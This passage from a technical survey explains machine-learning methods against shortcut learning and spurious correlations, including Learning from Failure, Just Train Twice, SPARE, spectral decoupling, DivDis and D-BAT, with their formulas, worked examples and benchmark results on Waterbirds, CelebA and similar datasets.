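Nam and colleagues found that the same correlation badly hurt performance on one task but barely affected it on the other. They call the shortcut malignant in the first case and benign in the second. With a malignant shortcut, the training loss on bias-aligned examples quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose before it began to fall. With a benign shortcut, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

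These pairs are lopsided, however, because networks learn the colour and the damage almost perfectly when nothing interferes. The rule fails in Waterbirds, where bird and background are more evenly matched. When Kirichenko and colleagues swapped the two, the correlation lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 15 points in both directions. The two features can't both be the easier one, so a shortcut can evidently do some harm without being easier.

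### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure (LfF), which Nam and colleagues built on these observations, trains a bias model and the main model at the same time.

Nobody tells the bias model what the shortcut is. Its loss function makes it neglect whatever it finds hard. Write *p* for the probability that a model gives to the true class. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is −log *p*. The bias model instead minimizes the generalized cross-entropy

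(1 − *p*<sup>q</sup>) / *q*,

where *q* lies between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Differentiating it gives

gradient of generalized cross-entropy = *p*<sup>q</sup> × gradient of cross-entropy,

so an example loses influence when the model gives its true class a low probability. The next table works this out for *q* = 0.7, the value in the paper. As with the product of experts, the error signal under cross-entropy is 1 − *p*.

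| Probability of the true class | Error signal, cross-entropy | Factor *p*<sup>0.7</sup> | Error signal, generalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Under cross-entropy, the example in the last row produces a gradient about ten times as large as the example in the first row. Under the generalized loss, its gradient is less than half as large as the first example's. The bias model therefore keeps reinforcing what it has already partly learned, which strengthens its early preference for the shortcut.

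The main model trains with cross-entropy, but each example has a weight that compares the two models' cross-entropy losses on it:

weight = *L*<sub>bias</sub> / (*L*<sub>bias</sub> + *L*<sub>main</sub>).

Suppose most 7s in the training data are green, and the main model currently gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 for both a green 7 and a red 7. Its loss on each is 0.51. The bias model relies on colour, so it gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 for the green 7 (a loss of 0.05) and 0.05 for the red 7 (a loss of 3.00).

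- Green 7, bias-aligned: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.51) = 0.09
- Red 7, bias-conflicting: 3.00 / (3.00 + 0.51) = 0.85

The red 7 counts more than nine times as much. In practice, Nam and colleagues use a moving average of the losses, which makes training more stable.

When 99.5% of the Colored MNIST training images were bias-aligned, LfF raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. Group DRO, which used the colour labels, reached 59.7%. At 95% alignment, LfF's gain was smaller, from 77.6% to 85.4%. On CelebA, LfF raised accuracy on bias-conflicting faces from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%.

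This approach depends on a bias model that has learned only the shortcut. When Nam and colleagues trained theirs with ordinary cross-entropy instead, it also learned to recognize some of the digits and classified about half of the bias-conflicting images correctly. When 99% of the training images were bias-aligned, this change reduced the main model's accuracy from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than standard training.

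LfF also improved accuracy in a case that its intended mechanism does not fully explain. Nam and colleagues collected 1,941 training photographs of six actions in typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall, and 654 test photographs of the same actions elsewhere. They kept atypical pictures out of the training set, which should have left hardly any bias-conflicting examples to emphasize, yet LfF raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. They credit the extra weight on relatively hard examples. If they are right, the method does something more general than finding exceptions to a shortcut.

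### Just Train Twice

*Just Train Twice* does away with the special loss and the parallel training. Its method, JTT, has three steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way for *T* epochs, or passes through the data.
2. Put every training example that it misclassifies into an error set.
3. Train a new network, showing it each example in the error set λ times per epoch and every other example once.

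Training of the first network must stop at the right time. If the network trains too long, it memorizes the exceptions and the error set ends up empty. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked well.

The paper reports how much more common each group is in the error set than in the training data. For Waterbirds, those ratios imply roughly these numbers:

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of the error set |
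|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 19% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 27% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 53% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 1% |

The error set from JTT's first network contains most of the waterbirds on land but well under half of the landbirds on water. Its largest group is waterbirds on water, which the shortcut classifies correctly. This is probably because only 23% of the training images are waterbirds, so a half-trained network tends to predict "landbird". JTT therefore corrects the class imbalance as well as the shortcut, and both corrections matter. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. The choice of individual images hardly mattered, since replacing each one with a random image from the same group still gave 86%.

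Worst-group accuracy on four datasets was as follows:

| Dataset | Standard training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

JTT closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO on average, but only about half of it on MultiNLI, where errors don't identify the shortcut well. The worst group there, neutral sentence pairs with a negation word, was only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data. JTT's best result of the four datasets appears to be on CivilComments, although balancing toxic and non-toxic comments alone does about as well as group DRO there.

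The error set also has to stay fixed for long stretches. When the researchers recomputed it from the second network's mistakes every 10 epochs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50. They did not establish why. One plausible explanation is that once a network stops relying on the background, it makes other kinds of mistakes, which no longer identify bias-conflicting examples.

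### Weak models for language tasks

In language tasks, a weak model can replace the hand-designed bias model in the product of experts. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) limits the weak model's data, briefly training a model of the same design as the main one on a small random sample. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) limits the weak model's capacity by using a much smaller version of BERT.

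Under either restriction, the bias model should learn little beyond superficial patterns. A model can learn from a small sample of sentence pairs that shared words go with entailment, but it probably can't learn what changes when "paid" becomes "was paid by". The main model's training then uses the bias model's probabilities exactly as it would use those of a hand-built bias model, through either the product of experts or confidence regularization.

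With a weak bias model, designers don't need to know that word overlap is the problem, but they have to choose how weak to make the model. If it is too strong, the main model again fails to gain legitimate knowledge. Utama and colleagues reduce this effect by raising the bias model's probabilities to a power that shrinks during training. This makes the probabilities more even and moves training back towards the standard kind, so the main model can still learn from examples it initially neglected.

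### Separating the groups in the first epochs

JTT relies on trial and error to time its first stage. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, give a theoretical reason to look at the very beginning of training. They analyse a two-layer network on data in which each example is the sum of a core feature, a shortcut and random noise. In the first steps of training, the network behaves almost like a linear model, so they can calculate how fast each feature's contribution to the output grows.

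For two equally common classes, their result takes a simple form. Let α be the share of bias-aligned examples, and let *s* and *c* be the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature (the squared lengths of their vectors). The shortcut's contribution grows faster than the core feature's when

(2α − 1) · *s* > *c*.

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of aligned examples minus the share of conflicting ones. At 95% alignment, the shortcut needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. At 75% it must be twice as strong, and at 50% no strength is enough.

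When the condition holds, the network's output moves towards the correct label on aligned examples and away from it on conflicting ones. When the condition narrowly fails, the output moves towards the correct label on both kinds, but more slowly on conflicting examples. The conflicting examples may then form a separate cluster in the outputs even though the network classifies them correctly. A method that collects only misclassified examples would miss them, which may be one reason JTT missed so many landbirds on water.

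A second theorem shows that if the shortcut has much less noise relative to its size than the core feature has, the output on majority examples at the end of this nearly linear phase depends almost entirely on the shortcut. In this theory, a feature is "simple" if it has little noise relative to its size, even if a person would not call it simple.

The resulting method, SPARE, works as follows:

1. Train a network for one or two epochs.
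2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's outputs, choosing the number of clusters by a standard measure of how well separated they are.
3. Continue training with a sampling scheme that draws more often from small clusters and less often from large ones.

The separation measure also determines how close the sampling comes to full balance. In the comparison by Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, SPARE reached 91.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, while JTT reached 83.1% and 81.5%. On a five-class version of Colored MNIST with 99.5% alignment, SPARE scored 83.0% and JTT 74.5%. Standard training and LfF both scored 0.0%, and their average accuracies of 20.1% and 25.0% were close to the 20% expected from guessing.

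They also tried SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, nine broad classes of ordinary photographs for which nobody had listed the shortcuts. They inspected the clusters after 2, 4, 6 and 8 epochs and saw that the network associated green leaves with insects, so it mistook many frogs for insects. SPARE raised accuracy on the minority group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%. But that group probably has only 26 test images, since all its reported accuracies are multiples of 1/26. The gain would then be three more frogs classified correctly. The discovery of the leaf shortcut is more convincing than the size of the improvement, though a person still had to look at the clusters and recognise what the images in them had in common.

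### Strong features instead of simple ones

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the simplicity assumption fails when the task changes, for example from classifying digits to classifying colours. They instead propose a "strong spurious assumption", that a model becomes biased only when the spurious feature is stronger than the core feature in the network's learned representation.

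Their method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), starts from a fully trained network and computes the average feature vector, or centroid, of each class. If colour is a strong shortcut for telling circles from stars, and most circles are red and most stars purple, then a purple circle will lie closer to the centroid of the stars. NSF takes such misplaced examples to be the minority group and proceeds in three steps:

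1. Average the majority and the minority of each class separately, then take the midpoint of the two averages as the centre that the class would have without the correlation.
2. Learn a rescaling of the features that moves every example towards its class's new centre. Features that vary with the shortcut shrink, while those that vary with the class survive.
3. Refit the classifier on equal samples from the two groups.

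Li and colleagues prove that the misplacement identifies the minority in a simple model of the data, where the core feature has size 1, the shortcut has size *B*, and a share ρ of the examples is aligned. Conflicting examples lie closer to the wrong centroid when (2ρ − 1)*B*<sup>2</sup> > 1. With *B*<sup>2</sup> as the shortcut's strength, the same inequality determines which feature a network learns faster in the analysis behind SPARE. The strong spurious assumption replaces "learned first" with "dominant at the end", but in these models both hold under the same condition.

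NSF has a safeguard that the earlier methods lack. If every example of a class lies closest to its own centroid, there is no sign of a strong shortcut, and NSF leaves that class out when it learns the rescaling. Li and colleagues also swapped target and shortcut on CelebA, so that the network predicted gender and hair colour was the shortcut. The method did not destroy the core feature in this reversed task. Worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 92.4%, but average accuracy fell by more, from 98.6% to 95.8%.

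In the usual direction, NSF reached 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA and 73.1% on MultiNLI, with no group labels for training or validation. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, it raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 70.2%, while group DRO reached 74.5%. The Waterbirds figure depends on a balanced validation set, from which Li and colleagues learn the rescaling. Even without labels, that set contains far more exceptions to the shortcut than a practitioner could expect. They also name weak shortcuts as a limitation.

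### Using the assumption to choose data

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, keep the original assumption and state it as the same condition, (2α − 1) · *s* > *c*, which they derive for very wide networks. They prove that under this condition, the expected loss is below log 2 on majority examples and above log 2 on minority examples during some early period of training. A two-class model has a loss of log 2 when it gives each class a probability of one half.

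Common difficulty scores depend on the loss, so on Waterbirds they largely measure whether the background is unusual for the bird. Anyone who selects training data by these scores may therefore treat a blurred, barely recognisable landbird in a forest as easier than an ordinary one over a lake.

Fazla and Hashemi score each example separately for the shortcut and core features. They first train a shortcut model for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, they give every example the weight exp(−loss / median loss). An example with a tenth of the median loss gets a weight of 0.90, and one with five times the median gets 0.007, so training concentrates on examples the model already fits well. Then they train a core model in combination with the frozen shortcut model, much as in a product of experts. An example's two scores are its average losses over training under the two models.

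Fazla and Hashemi use the core model only to measure how difficult examples are. They use the scores to choose a small training set, starting with examples that were hard for the shortcut model and filling the remaining places with easy ones that cover a range of core difficulty. They then train a new network on this set in the standard way. With 10% of the Waterbirds training images, worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced training on all of them. On Colored MNIST, the figures were 83.4% and 56.6%.

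Because Waterbirds is artificial, they could check whether the core score measures the bird by training a network on the birds without the backgrounds and comparing its scores with those of the core model. For the 100 examples with the highest core scores, the cosine similarity was 0.918, where 1 would mean the two sets of scores were exactly proportional. The final accuracy is less surprising given that training on a small part of this dataset, chosen with group labels, also works well. In their own comparison, a set that used group labels to include minority examples first, and was otherwise random, reached 92.7%, slightly more than their method reached without the labels.

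### Splitting the data at the median

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the assumption the "shortcut-first hypothesis" but uses it more cautiously. After a period of standard training, the method measures how much closer each example is to the average of its own class than to the average of the other class, a difference called the prototype margin. It then splits the training data at the median margin and treats the two halves as environments. Further training penalizes differences in the model's performance between the two halves.

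A median split requires no guess about how rare bias-conflicting examples are. If the margin separates them perfectly from the rest and they make up at most half of the data, they all end up in the lower half. But they may still be a small share of that half. In Waterbirds, where 5% of the training images conflict with the shortcut, the lower half could be at most 10% conflicting. Wang and colleagues report an experiment in which conflicting examples made up 68% of one half and 1% of the other. This implies that about a third of all the examples were conflicting, a much easier case than Waterbirds.

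ProME then saves the network at several points in training, fits a new final layer to each version with group-labelled validation data, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. That accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. The shortcut-first hypothesis may account for little of this performance. In a controlled comparison, margins from the network in training gave 78.9% worst-group accuracy before final-layer retraining, while margins from a separate, frozen network gave 69.0%. Retraining the final layer removed this advantage, bringing the two to 90.3% and 90.6% respectively. Kirichenko and colleagues had already reached 92.9% on Waterbirds by retraining the final layer of a network from standard training.

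### Where group labels remain

These methods usually train without group labels, but many of the published results still rely on them for model selection.

| Method | Use of group labels |
|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | None to set *q*, which Nam and colleagues took from earlier work; validation groups for tuning in the comparison by *Just Train Twice* |
| Just Train Twice | Validation groups for tuning *T*, λ and the other settings |
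| SPARE | Validation groups for choosing the separation epoch on the benchmarks; visual inspection on Restricted ImageNet |
| Neutralizing Spurious Features | None |
| Memorization-guided de-biasing | None, with training settings from earlier studies of the same datasets |
| ProME | Validation groups for tuning, for fitting the final layer and for choosing the network |

The dependence is severe for the two oldest methods, JTT and LfF. When *Just Train Twice* chose settings by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. LfF's fell from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA. All four lower figures are below what standard training achieved when tuned on worst-group accuracy. Li and colleagues nevertheless list JTT as needing no validation labels and quote the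 86.7%, so their table understates the difference in what the two methods require.

JTT can be tuned with few group labels. It still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images, though it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. Those labels also protect against a wrong assumption. If the core feature is the easier one and extra weight on the errors does harm, tuning can set λ to 1, which turns JTT back into standard training. A method that uses no group labels lacks this check on whether it has suppressed the right feature.

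## Methods that make the network learn more than its simplest solution

In most photographs of ducks, both the bird and the water predict the label, and a network could learn to use both. Some researchers therefore attribute shortcut learning to how the network learns, since it stops learning new features once one easy feature fits the training data.

These methods make different assumptions about the easy feature. Some suppress it during training so that the network can learn harder features. Others train several solutions that use different features and choose between them later, which leaves open the possibility that the easy feature is the right one.

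### How completely a network can ignore a harder feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which each feature has a precisely defined complexity, the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. They give the example of telling white swans from bears. A simple boundary based on colour fails on polar bears, but using shape, which is almost always right, requires a complicated boundary.

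In one dataset, each example is a list of 50 numbers, any one of which is enough to determine the label perfectly. One number is simpler to use than the rest because a single threshold on it separates the two classes. On each of the other 49, the classes lie in five alternating bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. To find out which numbers trained networks used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a number's values among the examples, which broke its link to the label. Shuffling the simple number reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 others had no effect on accuracy and almost none on the networks' scores.

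Shah and colleagues found that fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on a simple input feature instead of complex ones. This held even with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

The networks still relied on the simple number even when this lowered their accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the simple number could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each of the others, now with seven bands, could predict it every time. The networks memorized most of the training examples where the simple number failed, and scored about 95% on the test data. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not change this.

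Shah and colleagues also introduced the paired images of digits and vehicles. Four standard architectures classified the pairs perfectly by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. These results only show what the network's output depends on. Kirichenko and colleagues later retrained the last layer and found that a few mismatched pairs in the training data are enough for the features feeding that layer to represent the vehicle.

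Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks, a common remedy, did not help on these datasets because all of the networks had learned the same simple feature. Adversarial training, another common remedy, uses inputs altered slightly to cause errors, but networks trained this way still did not use the complex features.

All of this evidence comes from constructed data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that such datasets are popular because it is hard to define a feature in general, and they offer a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues present the idea that real shortcuts are simple as a hypothesis.

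### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named the likely mechanism gradient starvation, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues worked out the mathematics in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). An example's error signal is one minus the probability that the network gives to the true class. With two classes, it starts at about 0.5. Once the network can use the water alone to classify a picture of a waterbird correctly with a probability of 0.99, the error signal is 0.01, so the picture's influence on learning the shape of the bill is a fiftieth of what it was at the start.

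By definition, the background starves the bird if strengthening the background in the data lowers the trained network's response to the bird. This has been proved to happen in a two-class task when the two features are coupled and one is stronger. The proof covers very wide networks, whose output is almost a linear function of their parameters.

Starvation can also be useful, because ignoring weaker features protects the network from overfitting when the dominant feature also works on the test data. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a thought experiment from earlier work, in which a network learns from a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. The network can predict every best move in the book by finding the arrows. They argue that learning to find arrows is harmless in itself but removes the incentive to learn chess.

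#### Spectral decoupling

Their remedy changes one term of the loss. Write *y* for the label, coded as +1 or −1, and *z* for the logit, the raw score that the network computes before turning it into a probability. Spectral decoupling drops the usual ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty on the parameters and penalizes the logits instead:

loss = Σ<sub>i</sub> [ log(1 + exp(−*y<sub>i</sub>* *z<sub>i</sub>*)) + (λ/2) *z<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup> ].

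Let α<sub>i</sub> be the error signal from example *i*. With the usual penalty, the equation for how α<sub>i</sub> changes during training contains the error signals of all the examples that share features with example *i*, so a strong feature in some examples affects what the network learns from others. With the logit penalty, these terms cancel and training settles where

log((1 − α<sub>i</sub>) / α<sub>i</sub>) = α<sub>i</sub> / λ.

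For λ = 0.1, the solution is α = 0.16, which corresponds to a logit of 1.63 toward the true class and a probability of 0.84 for that class. This logit is ideal for every example. A shortcut that is right on only most pictures cannot produce it for all of them, so the network can still reduce its loss by learning features that handle the exceptions.

On the red-and-green version of Colored MNIST, spectral decoupling reached 68.4% accuracy on the test data, compared with 23.7% for standard training and 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. Pezeshki and colleagues found that the network trained with spectral decoupling still used colour. On blank coloured images, where colour pointed to the wrong answer, it scored 9.4%, the same as the standard network. But it was much less confident in those answers, and when a digit was present, the shape usually outweighed the colour.

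They chose the settings for this experiment on the test environment, as was done for the other methods in the comparison, and they warn that this is not possible in general. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The version used on CelebA pulls the logits towards a target value other than zero, with a separate target and strength for each hair colour. These four settings can also correct for the rarity of blond hair, so the improvement may not be due to decoupling alone.

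The method assumes that features are unbalanced and that more balance would help. It leaves the stronger feature in use and does not assume that this feature is wrong.

### The feature sieve

A more aggressive approach erases easy features. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, start from the idea that simple features appear in a network's early layers and then crowd out complex ones further up. Their method, SIFER, works as follows:

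1. Train the main network as usual. At the same time, train a small auxiliary network to predict the label from one of the main network's intermediate layers. Its errors do not change the main network, so it can only use features that are already there.
2. After a set number of steps, freeze the auxiliary network and adjust the main network's layers below it until the auxiliary network can no longer tell the classes apart.
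3. Return to ordinary training, and repeat.

The second step minimizes a "forgetting loss", the cross-entropy between the auxiliary network's output and equal probabilities for all classes. With two classes, the loss is 1.52 for an output of 0.95 and 0.05, and reaches its minimum of 0.69 when both probabilities are 0.5. Placing the auxiliary network higher up, or giving it more layers, lets it find and erase more complex features.

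Tiwari and Shenoy concede that a simple feature may be the best one in some datasets. They therefore use accuracy on validation data to choose the position of the auxiliary network and the strength of forgetting, with no forgetting as one of the options. In a test on red and green digits where colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the resulting network classified by shape with 99.5% accuracy when the validation data had random colours, and by colour with 99.6% accuracy when it had random shapes.

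The sieve worked less well when the core feature was hard to learn. On the pairs of digits and vehicles, it reached 62.4% accuracy on the vehicles with validation data in which the digits were random, compared with 58.1% for standard training, but results varied between runs by more than this difference.

On the action photographs of Nam and colleagues, the sieve reached 72.1% when a fifth of the test images served as validation data, and 65.8% when the validation images came from the training set. Images from the training set contain no exceptions to the shortcut, so they can't show that the background is the wrong feature, and the method has to rely on its built-in bias against easy features. For CelebA, Tiwari and Shenoy chose the settings by accuracy averaged over the groups. This requires group labels on the validation data, although their comparison lists the method as using no knowledge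 of the shortcut.

Simplicity is easy to confuse with spuriousness. For instance, *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes group DRO as a way to reduce reliance on simple patterns, although group labels work for shortcuts of any complexity.

### Many models with dissimilar gradients

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) accept that the training data cannot show which feature is the shortcut. They do not try to fix the network's preference during training, but argue that the missing information is needed only afterward, to choose among several finished models.

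They train a collection of small classifiers on top of shared features. To make the classifiers differ, they compare input gradients, which measure how much a classifier's top score would change if each part of its input changed slightly. The training objective is

Σ<sub>i</sub> *L*(*g<sub>i</sub>*) + λ Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> Σ<sub>k</sub> ∇*g<sub>i</sub>*(*h<sub>k</sub>*) · ∇*g<sub>j</sub>*(*h<sub>k</sub>*),

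where *g<sub>i</sub>* is a classifier, *L* its ordinary loss and *h<sub>k</sub>* the features of training example *k*. Suppose the input has just two parts, a digit and a vehicle. Two classifiers that both use the digit have gradients (1, 0) and (1, 0), whose product is 1. If one switches to the vehicle, its gradient becomes (0, 1) and the product falls to 0. Both still fit the training labels, so the penalty is the only thing that separates the two arrangements.

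The main test uses collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph from CIFAR-10. All four predict the label perfectly in training. Teney and colleagues test each model on four sets of collages, one for each picture, in which only that picture still matches the label. The table shows the accuracy of the best model in the collection for each picture, so 50% means that no model learned to use that picture.

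| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this picture predicts the label | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Standard, 32 models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| Spectral decoupling, 32 models | 99.1% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| Dissimilar gradients, 8 models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Dissimilar gradients, 96 models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

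Networks trained from 32 random starting points all became digit classifiers. Spectral decoupling did no better, which fits the mathematics above, because a perfect shortcut can give every example the ideal score by itself and other features cannot improve on it. The method needs some training examples that the shortcut gets wrong, and the red-and-green digits included such examples.

The gains on natural images were small. The best of 64 models scored 67.1% on the action photographs with the gradient penalty and 64.9% without it, while spectral decoupling reached 67.0%. The standard models averaged 62.0%, ten points above the baseline of Nam and colleagues, so part of the improvement reported for later methods on this dataset may come from better starting features.

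All these figures belong to the model that did best on the test data, which nobody could identify in practice without labelled test images. Teney and colleagues defend this as a measure of what a perfect selection rule could achieve. They also checked that the winners were not merely lucky. Models that had done best on art paintings were better at detecting horses and people in a separate photo collection, with an AUC of 79.7% compared with 74.6% for models trained without the penalty. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one.)

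### DivDis

Comparing gradients becomes harder as images grow. When Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, doubled the width and height of the collages, 16 models with dissimilar gradients learned only the digit. Their method, DivDis, compares predictions instead. It needs unlabelled images from the setting where the model will be used, and the shortcut and the core feature must indicate different labels in some of them.

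Take a training set with cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier of animals and a classifier of backgrounds both fit it perfectly, but they disagree about a cow in the desert. DivDis trains one network with several final layers, called heads, and usually two. The heads must agree with the training labels and give unrelated answers on the unlabelled pictures. The objective has three parts:

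Σ<sub>i</sub> *L*(*f<sub>i</sub>*) + λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> *I*(*f<sub>i</sub>*, *f<sub>j</sub>*) + λ<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> *R*(*f<sub>i</sub>*).

Here *L* is the ordinary loss of head *f<sub>i</sub>* on the labelled data. *I* is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, a measure of how much one prediction reveals about the other:

*I*(*f<sub>i</sub>*, *f<sub>j</sub>*) = Σ<sub>a,b</sub> *p*(*a*, *b*) log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) *p<sub>j</sub>*(*b*)) ],

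where *p*(*a*, *b*) is how often head *i* predicts class *a* while head *j* predicts class *b*. *R* penalizes a head whose predictions on the unlabelled data depart from an expected mix of classes, which stops it from giving the same answer everywhere.

Suppose head A classifies by the background, and the unlabelled pictures show cows and camels on grass and sand in all four combinations equally often.

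| Head B classifies by | Agreement with head A | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| The background | 100% | 0.69 |
| The background, with the answers reversed | 0% | 0.69 |
| The animal | 50% | 0 |

Lee and colleagues do not simply reward disagreement, because a head that always contradicts head A still depends on the background (middle row).

#### Choosing a head

The second stage uses a few labels to pick one head. DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ, a person labels the top few (16 in most experiments), and the method selects the head that is most accurate on them. Labelling a cow in the desert, for example, helps distinguish a head that recognises cows from one that recognises grass, whereas both would be right about a cow on grass. On the pairs of digits and vehicles, one label chosen this way was enough, compared with about 32 when pictures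 were picked at random.

Lee and colleagues also prove a bound for random labels. If the best head's error rate is lower than the next best head's by Δ, then

*m* = 2 (log 2*N* − log δ) / Δ<sup>2</sup>

labels suffice to pick the best of *N* heads with probability at least 1 − δ. For two heads 30 points apart, 98 labels give 95% certainty. For 20 heads the number rises only to 149. A person can even choose without any new labels, by looking at heat maps of the image regions that each head uses.

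#### When the shortcut is perfect

Reweighting methods have nothing to work with if the training set contains no bias-conflicting examples. Lee and colleagues created this situation by deleting the minority groups from standard datasets. They also built new tasks from other attributes in CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Task (shortcut) | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
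| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| MultiNLI (negation) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |
| CelebA: open mouth (lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA: attractive (smiling) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA: wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA: heavy make-up (big lips) | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |

DivDis uses more information than the other methods here, because it trains on unlabelled pictures that break the correlation. Its advantage does not come from the labels alone. On Waterbirds, using the labels to choose between two independently trained models gave only 36.0%, and DivDis with four labels beat last-layer retraining with 128. The exception is the wavy-hair task, where DivDis did worse than standard training.

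DivDis is less impressive on the ordinary versions of the datasets, which do contain exceptions. It scored 85.6% on Waterbirds, close to *Just Train Twice*, but only 55.0% on CelebA's hair-colour task, far below it. However, DivDis is easier to tune. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered its score by 4.6 points on Waterbirds and not at all on CelebA, whereas *Just Train Twice* lost far more on both.

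The gain was smaller in a medical example. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung include the drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. DivDis raised the AUC for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737. However, Lee and colleagues had arranged the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which requires already knowing that drains are the problem.

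### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at the same time. D-BAT trains whole models one after another, because training them together proved unstable. The first model learns in the standard way. The next must fit the training labels while contradicting the first on the unlabelled data. For two classes, the penalty on an unlabelled picture is

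−log [ *p*<sub>1</sub>(0) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1) + *p*<sub>1</sub>(1) *p*<sub>2</sub>(0) ],

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two models' probabilities. If the existing model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 and the new one agrees, the penalty is 1.71. If the new one gives it 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where colour and shape both determine the label, an existing model uses only colour, and the unlabelled data contain the combinations missing from training. The next model then uses only shape.

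In experiments with perfect shortcuts, D-BAT's gains depended on which unlabelled images it used. On pairs of digits and clothes, accuracy on the clothes rose from 52.9% to 94.8% when the unlabelled images came from the test distribution, and to 89.0% when they showed other kinds of clothing. On digits and vehicles, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 73.3% with unlabelled cars and trucks, but only to 58.0% with frogs, cats and other things. In a tumour-detection task across hospitals, D-BAT raised accuracy at a new hospital from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% with images from another.

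D-BAT and DivDis do not assume that the simple solution is wrong. Pagliardini and colleagues say that complex features are not inherently better, and that their aim is to search among the few simplest hypotheses instead of always taking the simplest.

### The unlabelled data have to be right

The need for unlabelled target data is a practical obstacle, since a hospital that has not yet installed a system may have no images. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the mix of aligned and conflicting examples in the unlabelled data also matters, and that DivDis and D-BAT need different mixes.

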